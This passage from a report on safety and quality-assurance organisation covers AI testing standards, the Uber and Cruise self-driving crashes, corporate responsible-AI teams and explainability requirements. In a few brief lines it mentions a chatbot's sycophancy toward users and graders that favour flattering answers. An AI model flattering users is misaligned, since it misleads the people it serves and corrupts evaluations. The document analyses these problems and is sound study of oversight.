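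Testers also lack a complete specification, since nobody can write down every good reply to a woman who asks whether to leave her husband. They therefore have no reliable way to tell what the output should be, which they call the oracle problem. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a 2020 technical report on testing AI systems, describes some ways around it. In metamorphic testing, a tester changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. For example, she might change only the name on a loan application and check that the decision stays the same, without needing to know whether the decision was right. In back-to-back testing, she gives the same inputs to two versions of a system and examines where the outputs differ.

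AI developers often score open-ended answers with human raters or another model. Either can favour confident or flattering answers, so someone must test the graders too. Fixing one fault in a model may also change unrelated behaviour, whereas a fix in ordinary software usually leaves unrelated features working. For example, further training to make a model less flattering might make it less helpful with code. Testers therefore need to repeat most of their tests after each repair.

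ISO/IEC 25010, the general international standard for software quality, added safety as a main characteristic in its 2023 revision. ISO/IEC 25059, published the same year, extends an earlier version of that standard to AI, with qualities such as robustness, transparency and an operator's ability to intervene. Companies can therefore treat explainability as a quality requirement like any other. The standard gives them a shared vocabulary, but they still have to choose their own tests and thresholds.

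ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies to the company rather than the product. It requires the company to assess the risks of its AI systems, assign responsibilities and audit itself. The EU's AI Act contains a related duty to manage quality. A certificate shows that the company has a management system, but it doesn't show that a particular model is safe. A Danish study of certified workplaces gives reason for caution, since safer companies may be the ones that apply for certification.

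### Who runs the tests

AI developers tend to work more like Microsoft did after 2014 than before. The researchers who train a model run most of the capability tests because they need the scores to decide what to try next. Product teams run A/B tests, safety teams test for dangerous behaviour, and some companies give outside evaluators access before a release.

DORA's findings suggest that this is an efficient way to find ordinary faults, but AI creates a problem that most software does not. Over many rounds, researchers who keep the changes that raise a test score will favour changes that suit that particular test. Some of the questions may also have been in the model's training data. Either way, the score rises faster than the ability it is supposed to measure.

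A company can reduce the problem by keeping some tests secret from the developers and giving them to a group that plays no part in training. This is a form of technical independence. The group could run the secret tests as a final check before each release, while the researchers use their own fast tests for daily work.

### Inside QA, beside it or checking it

A company with both QA staff and a safety team can place the safety team within QA, place it alongside QA, or have it check QA's work. None of the studies above compared these arrangements, so the arguments for each rely largely on failures elsewhere.

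Putting safety inside QA turns each known harm into a test that every new version must pass. A model that gives instructions for making a nerve agent would fail in the same way as one that crashes. Testing this way is fast, and automatic tests are hard to forget. OpenAI moved in this direction when it committed to treating behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch. But the tests cover only the harms that somebody has already thought of, and QA managers under pressure to release may be tempted to loosen a threshold that keeps causing delays.

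If safety and QA are separate teams, each designs its own tests and reports separately to whoever decides on the launch. The safety team can then ask what could go wrong even when the product meets its requirements. But a problem can fall outside both teams' tests. At OpenAI in April 2025, neither the safety evaluations nor the A/B test was likely to detect harm to ordinary users who liked the chatbot too much. An executive who receives a clear score from QA and a vague concern from the safety team may also give the score more weight.

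In the checking arrangement, the safety team reviews whether QA's tests cover the main dangers, whether the thresholds make sense, and whether the results support the company's planned claims. Quality assurance under DO-178C and the US Navy's submarine safety office do a similar job. This team would have had the best chance of noticing that OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. If it relied on documents alone, however, it would depend on other people's analysis as much as the safety staff in the meetings about Columbia did. It therefore needs enough engineers and computing time to run some tests itself, and the authority to have missing tests added.

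A developer can also combine these arrangements, with more separation for more serious harms, as in the engineering standards. Product teams could test for spelling mistakes and slow replies themselves, a safety team could run its own tests for dangerous advice, and a separate group could check the evidence on the gravest risks, such as help with biological weapons. Harms are easier to classify than the product itself. An aircraft maker knows what its software controls, but the same chatbot may help a student with an essay and talk to someone in a mental health crisis. If the company based the level of independence on the chatbot's most common use, the level would be too low for the person in crisis.

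## Uber's self-driving unit before and after the 2018 crash

Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department when one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in March 2018. Cruise, a self-driving company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), had safety staff when one of its cars dragged a woman along a San Francisco street in 2023, but they could not ground the fleet.

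### Six seconds in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American transport accidents to find their causes rather than to assign legal blame. The account below comes mainly from its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

At about ten at night on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's self-driving software was traveling through Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 mph. A test operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Ahead of the car, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk.

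Uber's software detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It then classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and predicted the object's path from its type and its earlier positions. But whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that Herzberg was moving steadily across the road.

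| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
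| 1.5 | Other | Partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, too late to steer around her; a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The delay ends; an alarm sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | The operator turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

Uber had built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If avoiding a crash required harder or more sudden braking than Uber allowed, the software delayed braking while it checked the danger again. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the operator was supposed to step in if the danger was real, but no alert sounded when the delay began. If the permitted braking still could not prevent the crash after the delay, the car slowed gradually instead of braking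 hard to reduce the impact.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber turned it off whenever its own software was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

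### Faults and design choices

The software reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. Much of what went wrong happened because the car behaved as Uber had designed it to.

| What went wrong | Type of problem | Who could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian | Fault | QA, by testing with people pushing bicycles at night |
| The operator used her phone | Breach of a company rule | QA, by checking video from the camera inside the car |
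| The software discarded earlier positions | Design choice | Safety analysis |
| The software did not expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk | Design choice | Safety analysis |
| The car delayed braking and would not brake hard to soften a crash | Design choice | Safety analysis |
| Uber turned off the Volvo's emergency braking | Design choice | Safety analysis |
| Uber put one operator in the car instead of two | Operating choice | Safety analysis |

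The division is not exact, since a good tester might have noticed the discarded positions while investigating a wrong prediction. But the NTSB expected an experimental system to misclassify some objects, so it asked what would protect a pedestrian when that happened. Checking the software against its requirements would not answer that question.

Uber knew that pedestrians jaywalked. It trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that imitated jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered real ones. A safety analyst could have compared this training with the software's design and asked why the software wasn't also designed to handle jaywalkers.

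The choices also made one another worse. Removing the delay alone would have done little, because Uber limited how quickly the braking force could build up. By a rough calculation, if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before the impact, it would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph. With the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash, and the same maximum force, it would have hit her at about 23 mph.

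Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with its own emergency braking switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash with a dummy and found that a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

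### Nobody in charge of safety

Before the 2018 crash, Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations also served as safety manager, without any experience in safety management. The person who ran the road tests was therefore also responsible for judging whether they were too dangerous. A NASA division chief was in a similar position when he reviewed his own advice before Columbia's last flight.

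When the operator in the Tempe crash began her training in 2017, each test car carried two people. One watched the road while the other noted anything unusual on a laptop. In September and October 2017 Uber gave both jobs to one person. It had installed a tablet that made note-taking easier, and with one operator per car it could put more cars on the road. The NTSB concluded that the change gave the remaining operator more to do and removed someone who might have spotted a hazard or reminded her to watch the road.

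Long, uneventful drives make this job harder because people pay less attention to a machine as it becomes more reliable, which researchers call automation complacency. The operator had completed the same route in self-driving mode 73 times, and Uber's cars had travelled it about 50,000 times.

Each car had a camera facing the operator, but Uber's managers rarely checked the videos unless someone had reported a problem. From April 2017 to February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Those cases might have prompted a safety manager to check every operator. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed the Tempe operator's videos before the crash. She had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

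The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of protection against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's lax oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the failures of the software and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem", according to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019).

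Like the Shuttle commissions, the NTSB had no comparison group. Its argument is strongest on combined risk. Uber had a practical reason for each of its main choices, but each left more of the burden on the operator, and nobody at Uber was responsible for assessing their combined risk.

### What Uber built afterwards

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash, and Arizona suspended its permission to test a week later. Uber commissioned internal and external reviews, and resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018 with several changes:

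- **Organisation.** It created a separate safety department under a newly hired specialist, and brought in someone from aviation to run operational safety. The teams for training and operational safety moved out of the operations department and became independent of the developers and testers.
- **Safety management system.** It began to set up formal procedures for finding risks, controlling them and checking that the controls work.
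- **Supervision.** It returned to two operators per car. A new camera sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to her supervisor.
- **Raising concerns.** Any employee could report a safety problem and ask for testing to stop. This was a right to ask, not stop authority.
- **Software.** The car now kept an object's earlier positions, allowed for jaywalkers, and braked at once even if it could only soften the impact. The Volvo's emergency braking stayed on.

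The NTSB concluded that the safety management plan, together with better supervision, "begins to address" the weaknesses behind the crash. It thought the organisational changes might bring the most lasting benefit, and recommended that Uber finish the safety management system, which the company expected to take until 2024. In August 2020 Uber also promised to publish more safety information (Laing, 2020, *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*). That December it agreed to sell the unit to Aurora, another self-driving company, so Uber never finished the system.

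### Cruise's safety staff ask to stop

Cruise had much of what Uber had lacked, including a safety team, a plan for responding to serious incidents and, according to GM's 2022 annual report, a safety management system. After one of its cars hit a bus in March 2023, Cruise began investigating immediately and notified the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) the next day, according to the agency's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029*.

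On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. The car's software wrongly classified this as a side collision. The car was programmed to pull over after a minor collision, so it moved forward about 20 feet with the woman underneath, seriously injuring her. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, also found a mapping error in which the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane.

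Testing might have revealed the classification fault. But the design also let the car move after a collision without first making sure that nobody was underneath, and Uber's unit had failed to question design choices of this kind.

Cruise (2024) published a review of its dealings with regulators by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm it had hired. The lawyers interviewed 88 people and collected more than 205,000 documents. They found that Cruise's staff quickly worked out what had happened. At 3:45 a.m. the director of systems integrity told colleagues that the car had apparently moved after the impact. By 6:25 a.m. the chief operating officer was discussing it with other senior leaders.

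Early that afternoon, the safety and engineering teams asked the company's leaders whether to ground the fleet until engineers had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided the evidence did not justify it, given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event.

Cruise's representatives met several regulators and officials that day but did not mention the dragging in their initial meetings with state and federal regulators. They planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging and to answer questions, but in three meetings poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. Cruise also kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately, although its leaders knew by then that it had not. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor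 Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars.

The lawyers did not find that the evidence established intent to mislead regulators. They blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. One employee said staff had abandoned the incident plan because it required too much manual work.

The lawyers who conducted the review represented Cruise and GM, and they did not interview any regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, notes that the review does not cover GM's internal discussions. It also left out Cruise's safety processes, so it is good evidence of how executives treated a warning but provides little evidence of whether the safety staff did their ordinary work well.

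Cruise paused all its driving, recalled its software and appointed an interim chief safety officer, a new post. Vogt left, as did leaders from the legal, government affairs and safety teams. Cruise already had safety staff who raised the right question, so the new post would help mainly if its holder could overrule a chief executive or appeal to the board.

### Did the new roles make the cars safer?

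Neither company's record is enough to answer this, because both greatly reduced the driving that had put people at risk. By late 2019 Uber was testing only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph. A car at 25 mph has less than a third of the kinetic energy it has at 45 mph, so crashes would have become less severe whoever ran the safety department. Cruise never restarted its driverless service, and GM stopped funding its robotaxi work in December 2024.

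Serious injuries were also too rare for a quick comparison. The San Francisco crash was the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of Cruise driving. To show with 95% confidence that its pedestrian injury rate had fallen below one in five million miles, Cruise would have needed to drive about 15 million miles without another.

Uber's simulations are more direct evidence about the repairs. In them, the car running the September 2018 software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. But engineers who already knew how the crash had happened could have made those repairs without a safety department. Such a department is most useful when it finds new dangers before anyone is hurt, and simulating a past crash does not test whether it can do that.

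Uber's return to two operators was more cautious than Pennsylvania's guidance, which allowed one operator at speeds up to 25 mph. A safety department might have influenced this decision, but every company testing in the state was using two operators by 2019, so Uber might have done the same without a safety department.

The clearest evidence about the value of a safety role predates Cruise's reforms. Within a day of the crash, its safety and engineering teams raised the possibility of grounding the fleet. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, Cruise paused its driverless cars on 26 October, more than three weeks later and two days after California suspended its permit.

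## Responsible AI teams in large technology companies

Responsible AI (RAI) staff at large technology companies often work on harms that are hard to see, such as a recruitment tool that ranks women slightly below equally qualified men. Researchers have interviewed these staff many times but have produced little evidence on whether their work prevents harm.

### What 161 studies found

The broadest evidence comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, which covers 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. The reviewers started with 45 papers they already knew, then searched four computer science databases by keyword, made narrower searches in other fields, and followed citations until they found no new relevant papers. They kept only peer-reviewed studies that gathered evidence from people who work on AI in industry.

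| Method | Papers | Average number of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 106 | 27 |
| Surveys | 28 | 201 |
| Workshops | 26 | 12 |
| Watching and questioning people at work | 3 | |
| Controlled experiments | 2 | |

Some papers used more than one method. Interviews are a good way to learn how a job works and what frustrates the people who do it, but a poor way to learn what the job achieves. All nine reviewers have published papers of the kind they reviewed, and five work at Microsoft Research.

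Studies from 2019 to 2022 mostly describe individuals advocating for responsible AI on their own. Developers who tested whether a model treated groups of people unequally usually did so on their own initiative or after bad publicity. From 2023, more interviewees described set procedures for this testing, and companies had created specialised posts such as responsible AI engineer and policy analyst. Documenting data and models and explaining models to users also became more routine. Some employers now include documentation in staff performance targets.

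Most of these comparisons involve different people at different dates. Later studies may have recruited more specialists, which would make the work look more routine than it was for ordinary developers. One study avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners thought the industry had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

Responsible AI work remained a low priority, and more than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies rank it below other AI development. Interviewees describe severe understaffing and deadlines that leave time for only a superficial check. Many fear that assessments are becoming a box-ticking exercise. In one 2023 study, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some and used them to justify the model.

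These complaints deserve some skepticism, since staff in almost any department would say it needs more people. The 120 papers also don't represent 120 separate companies. But the complaints about deadlines are specific and recur in studies from 2019 to 2025.

The review includes no measurements of harm in products, such as a counterpart to the CDC's count of hospital infections. This may be partly because the reviewers' selection rules would have excluded a study that compared companies' incident records without involving their staff. The reviewers urge researchers to stop cataloguing familiar problems and start testing remedies inside companies. They also note that few of the studies cover generative AI, and call for research inside frontier developers.

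The reviewers advise companies to treat this work as permanent infrastructure, with dedicated staff, explicit responsibility for results and a route for raising concerns. They found that the prospect of regulation often persuades companies to invest in it, but they worry that the money may go to procedures that have little effect. They cite research on American anti-discrimination law, which led employers to build up human resources departments and procedures. Courts can treat such procedures as evidence of diligence even when the employer's practices have not changed.

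### How companies block the work

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) investigated the reasons for this gap between policy and practice. They contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, mostly current or former responsible AI staff at technology and consulting firms. Many others declined, often because they had signed non-disclosure agreements.

Few interviewees met open hostility, and most product teams agreed with them in principle. But the interviewees had little authority and had to rely on persuasion, which three features of their companies made difficult.

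Senior leaders set launch dates, and product managers control the time and money needed to meet them. A former engineer said no vice-president wanted to defend the ethics team when it got in the way of a launch. Product teams often asked for a review only after training the model, when changes were expensive.

Companies judge teams by a few numbers, such as revenue or monthly users. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that making its product less engaging would save more money than it cost, but he saw none while he was there. Engineers who agreed to test for fairness often asked what score they needed, perhaps 80% or 85%, and there was often no clear answer.

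Frequent reorganisations broke up working relationships, which made it harder for staff who relied on persuasion to know whom to persuade. One intern had three bosses in three months.

Staff who pressed their concerns took some personal risk. One man left the company where he had started the AI ethics work because he expected to have to blow the whistle one day and saw nothing that would protect him.

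The study mostly gives one side's view, and the researchers did not check whether the concerns were justified. They did interview four people who worked on machine learning outside RAI. One, a director, said small teams could not audit all of a company's products, and that each product team had its own standards and launch reviews. He also said that ethical problems rarely surfaced at his company, although academics had repeatedly criticised it for racial bias in its algorithms.

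Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers at large technology firms whether they had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Six replied, and only one had.

A few interviewees worked at companies with a stronger process, in which every product had an impact assessment at the start and a committee had to approve the sensitive ones. They usually liked this process. Others succeeded by avoiding the word "ethics" and offering to help make a better product.

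### Google's Ethical AI group

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI research group. Google executives told Gebru to retract a paper that criticised the company's technology or remove the Google authors' names from it. In early December 2020, after a dispute over this demand, Gebru said Google had fired her by email, while Google said it had accepted her resignation, according to *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021). Google locked Mitchell out of its network in January 2021 and dismissed her in February. The company said she had removed confidential documents and colleagues' private data from its systems (Fortune, 2021).

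That same week Google put ten research teams (VentureBeat's count), including Ethical AI, under one vice-president, Marian Croak. Croak said she wanted a more diplomatic debate in a polarised field. The change meant Ethical AI was no longer under Samy Bengio, the manager Gebru and Mitchell had reported to and considered an ally. He resigned in April, according to Bloomberg (2021).

Google thus responded to the dispute by centralising its teams. Five years later, its *Progress Report* (2026) describes responsible AI work as "fully embedded" in product development and research. But the company also has central experts who review the risks of new applications, and a forum at its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, that approves model releases. The report counts more than 350 exercises by one red team in 2025, but this figure doesn't show how often the findings changed a product.

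### Microsoft's ethics and society team

Microsoft had an Office of Responsible AI that wrote the company's rules, and an ethics and society team that helped product designers apply them. That team had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers in 2020. Microsoft later laid it off, the technology newsletter Platformer reported in *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*.

In October 2022 Microsoft cut the team to about seven people in a reorganisation and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. In a recording obtained by Platformer, John Montgomery, a vice-president, told the team that the chief executive and the chief technology officer wanted to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. He said the team was "evolving", with more of its work moving into product teams. Microsoft closed the rest of the team in March 2023, during a round of 10,000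 layoffs.

Microsoft had a great deal to gain from moving quickly. It told investors that every 1% of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. It kept its Office of Responsible AI and said it had been adding responsible AI staff there and in product teams for six years.

One of the team's last projects shows how hard such teams are to judge from outside. In 2022 the team warned that Bing Image Creator, which generates pictures from text, could imitate a living artist's style almost perfectly. It suggested blocking prompts that named living artists and creating a marketplace for artists' own work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in several countries without doing either. Microsoft says it changed the tool before the launch in response to the team's concerns. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft chose a different remedy.

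Microsoft still employs researchers in this field, including the five who worked on the 161-study review. It is hard to tell from this whether the product teams do what the ethics and society team used to do.

### Meta's Responsible AI team and its automated reviews

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. Most members joined the group that builds its generative AI products, and the rest went to AI infrastructure, according to Verdict. A spokesperson said the changes would "allow us to better scale to meet our future needs". Reuters linked the move to Meta's decision to put more resources into generative AI.

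Meta had a separate system for reviewing the risks of new features. Since 2012 it has been under an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, over how it handles personal data, and employees say this agreement made privacy reviews compulsory. Human reviewers had to approve a feature before Meta released it to billions of users.

In 2025 Meta began to automate its risk assessments. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, used internal documents to report for the American broadcaster NPR that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of them. A product team would fill in a questionnaire, and in most cases AI would immediately list the risks and requirements. The team would then confirm that it had met the requirements. Human review would remain for some cases, including those with new kinds of risk, but would no longer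 be the default.

Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would audit them, but the documents showed that it was also considering automation for AI safety and risks to young people. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, complained of "unfortunate mischaracterizations" by NPR, according to IAPP, the privacy profession's trade association. Meta said the changes had nothing to do with replacing human reviews. In October 2025 it cut an undisclosed number of jobs in its risk organisation. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reported that Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, explained that technology could now handle routine processes.

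Protti (2026), in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, describes the finished system. Meta carries out tens of thousands of reviews a year. AI makes the first pass in most cases, while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new or serious problems. AI also scans proposals and code during development, so it can flag problems before testing. Protti says the results are clearly better but gives no figures.

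Meta could publish some error rates for its automated risk assessments, because it audits those decisions. Suppose it makes 30,000 assessments a year, automates 90% of them, and misses a serious risk in one automated case in 200. It would miss 135 serious risks a year. If its auditors rechecked 1,000 automated cases at random, they should find about five of these misses. Rechecking 1,000 older human decisions would show whether people did any better, which is quite possible given how repetitive the work was.

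A product team cannot report a risk it has not noticed, so if an audit relied on the questionnaires alone, both the software and the auditor could still classify a dangerous feature as routine.

### Do the three cases fit the explanation?

The table compares the obstacles that Ali and colleagues found with what happened at the three companies.

| Obstacle | Google | Microsoft | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
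| Launches | No clear sign, since the dispute was about a research paper | An executive gave speed as the reason for shrinking the team | Most of the team joined a product group |
| Metrics | No clear sign | The team argued its case on Bing Image Creator partly in terms of damage to the brand | Meta judges product teams partly on how fast they launch |
| Reorganisation | The group lost a sympathetic manager | The team shrank from about 30 people to seven, then closed | The team broke up |
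| Personal risk | Both leaders lost their jobs | Staff lost their jobs, but in a general round of layoffs | Critics of the automated reviews asked for anonymity, fearing retaliation |

Reorganisation was an obstacle in all three cases, and Microsoft fits Ali and colleagues' explanation best overall. Google fits it least well, because its executives objected to what the group wanted to publish, an obstacle that Ali and colleagues do not list. Google is also poor independent evidence on personal risk, because many of Ali and colleagues' interviewees mentioned Gebru's departure, which had probably already affected how much at risk they felt.

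Journalists also tend to write about teams that close or quarrel with their managers, so a company that moved its specialists into product teams without trouble would probably not have made the news. None of these histories shows whether the products became more harmful afterwards.

### Should specialists work inside product teams?

Companies use "embedding" to mean either moving specialists into product teams, as Microsoft and Meta did, or giving the specialists' tasks to engineers and product managers who have other jobs, as Meta did with its questionnaire. The arguments for embedding are much stronger when the specialists themselves move.

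The best argument for placing specialists in product teams is probably timing. Ali and colleagues' interviewees had good experiences when teams consulted them while still choosing what to build. A specialist in the team can object to a dataset before anyone has trained a model on it, when fixing the problem would take a few days rather than delay the launch. She also works with the people who understand the model. Some product teams tried to hand all the ethics work to the central specialists, who did not know the model well enough to do it alone.

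Embedding also helps with scale. A central team of 30 people could not examine every product at a company the size of Microsoft, and tens of thousands of reviews a year would overwhelm almost any committee.

The main argument against embedding responsible AI work in product teams is about incentives. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that their employers do not mainly judge them on privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. A specialist embedded in the team has the expertise, but if the product manager decides her pay, she has the same reason to keep quiet as the safety staff paid by the Shuttle programme.

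Some risks affect many products at once. Microsoft's ethics and society team was studying the dangers of adding OpenAI's technology across the company's product range. A specialist who worked only on Bing might notice that it copied artists' styles without learning that another product did the same.

Responsible AI work is also easier to lose when the specialists are embedded in product teams. Employees and reporters notice when a company closes a central team. If managers gradually give 20 embedded specialists other work, there may be no announcement and no one left whose job is to object.

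Much therefore depends on whom the embedded specialist reports to. If a central office hires her, sets her pay and hears her appeals, she can join a team early without depending on its manager's goodwill. The central office can also compare reports from different products. As Google describes it, its current mix of embedded work and central reviews comes close to this, although Google does not say who sets the specialists' pay.

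Large companies reorganise often, so they could test these arguments. A company could embed specialists in a randomly chosen half of its product groups a year before the other half. Outside auditors who did not know which groups had specialists could then count the serious faults in each group's products. The review of 161 studies describes no experiment of this kind.

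## Explainability and interpretability specialists

Explainability specialists help explain a model's decisions to people, such as an applicant whose loan a bank's model turned down. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings, and some AI developers use their methods to look for dangerous behaviour before a release. The two jobs have different audiences, but testers can judge both kinds of explanation in much the same way, by checking whether the explanation correctly predicts what the model will do when something changes.

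### Writing a requirement that a tester can check

When a company treats explainability as a quality requirement, a tester needs to know who should understand what, and when. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2026) presents a guideline for such requirements and a tool in which a language model drafts a requirement from a user's complaint, checks the draft against the guideline and suggests changes.

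The tool produced one of the worst requirements in their study, for a mathematics app. It called for explanations to "make the user interface of the mathematics app easier to understand", and suggested tooltips, onboarding, clear error messages and reasons for permission requests. A tester could do little with this because it did not specify which parts of the interface confused people, when the explanations should appear, or how to tell whether they had worked.

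A better requirement for the same app might read:

When a pupil submits a wrong answer to an equation exercise, the app highlights the first line of the pupil's working that does not follow from the line before it. In a test of 100 prepared exercises, the app highlights the correct line in at least 95.

The tester can write 100 wrong solutions, note where each one goes wrong, submit them and count the results. The requirement covers one behaviour and has a trigger, an action and a pass mark. It also avoids words such as "clear" and "helpful", which two testers could read differently. Obaidi and colleagues' guideline calls for all of this in its ten properties, which include verifiability, completeness, objectivity and singularity (each requirement covers one thing).

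The mathematics app is an easy case, because a line of algebra either follows from the previous one or does not. For a loan refusal, the explanation also has to match what the model did. A letter telling an applicant that her debts were too high could be easy to understand and still be false. A tester can check the explanation by lowering the debts in the application, changing nothing else, and running the model again. If the model still refuses, the debts were at best part of the reason. This is close to the metamorphic testing that QA staff already use on AI systems.

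A requirement can follow the guideline and still be the wrong one. Obaidi and colleagues based the guideline on eight earlier sources, interviews with three developers and a survey of 20 practitioners. Correctness was among the properties the practitioners chose most often, but the researchers left it out because nobody can tell from the wording alone whether a requirement meets a real need. Asking users does not reliably solve this, because people tend to agree that they want an explanation when someone offers one, without thinking of the drawbacks. Sometimes it is better to change the confusing feature so that nobody needs an explanation, and one of the tool's three types of requirement covers such changes.

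In one of two tests of the tool, six practitioners who work with requirements each wrote three requirements by hand and then three with the tool. The average time fell from 1 minute 51 seconds to 1 minute 25 seconds, or 23.5%. But everyone wrote by hand first, so some of the saving may come from practice, and with six people the result only just reached statistical significance.

Eighteen software developers then compared the handwritten and tool-assisted requirements. They saw no significant difference in how easy the requirements would be to implement or how well written they were. When asked which version would be easier to implement, they chose the tool-assisted one 124 times and the handwritten one 107 times, with 93 ties.

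These tests provide more evidence about the tool than about the guideline. The practitioners followed the guideline even when they wrote by hand, so the study cannot show whether the guideline improves requirements. Nobody built the explanations to test whether users understood them, either.

### Who explains AI decisions

Few companies seem to give this work to a dedicated specialist. In *Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, divides the work among five roles, none of which is an explainability post.

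| Role | Part in explaining a decision |
|---|---|
| Product manager | Sets the requirements for explanations and considers how the system could affect people |
| AI development team | Builds and tests the model, preferring interpretable methods, and extracts explanations from it |
| Implementer | Uses the model's result and its explanation, with other evidence, to make the decision |
| Compliance teams, including the data protection officer | Check that the company follows the law and its own policies, and sometimes deal with complaints |
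| Senior management | Has overall responsibility for making sure that the system is explainable enough |

In a small company, one person may do several of these jobs. A company that buys its AI system from a supplier is still mainly responsible for making sure the system's decisions can be explained. The ICO is reviewing the guidance after a change in the law.

The compliance team and senior managers are supposed to get their assurances from the product manager, who also set the requirements for the explanations. This is a weakness because she is not independent of the product. A careful company would have someone else test a sample of explanations, as a bank's model validators test credit models.

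Interviews give a similar picture of who does the work. *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (Habiba, Habib and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 14 practitioners at 11 companies, nine of them German. Eight were data scientists, and the others included architects, a data engineer, a data manager, an AI ethics lead and an AI safety expert. One worked on explainable systems for insurers, but nobody had explainability in their job title. The sample came from personal contacts and referrals, so the study can't show how rare such posts are.

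The interviewees often used two methods, SHAP and LIME, to understand their models. LIME fits a simple model that imitates the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single case. SHAP divides a prediction among the facts that went into it:

prediction = average prediction + contribution of each fact

If a model gives an applicant a 12% chance of default when the average is 5%, SHAP might attribute 4 of the 7 extra percentage points to her debts, 2 to her short employment history and 1 to her postcode. These attributions always add up to the full difference, which can make the explanation look more conclusive than it is. The model would not necessarily give her an 8% chance if her debts were average, because it may treat debts differently in combination with a short employment history. Different methods can also give different explanations of the same prediction. Habiba and colleagues cite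 a study by Krishna and colleagues, who interviewed 25 data scientists about this problem.

The interviewees usually had to devise more tailored explanations for customers and managers. They often complained that it was hard to communicate with people without a technical background and that there was no standard approach.

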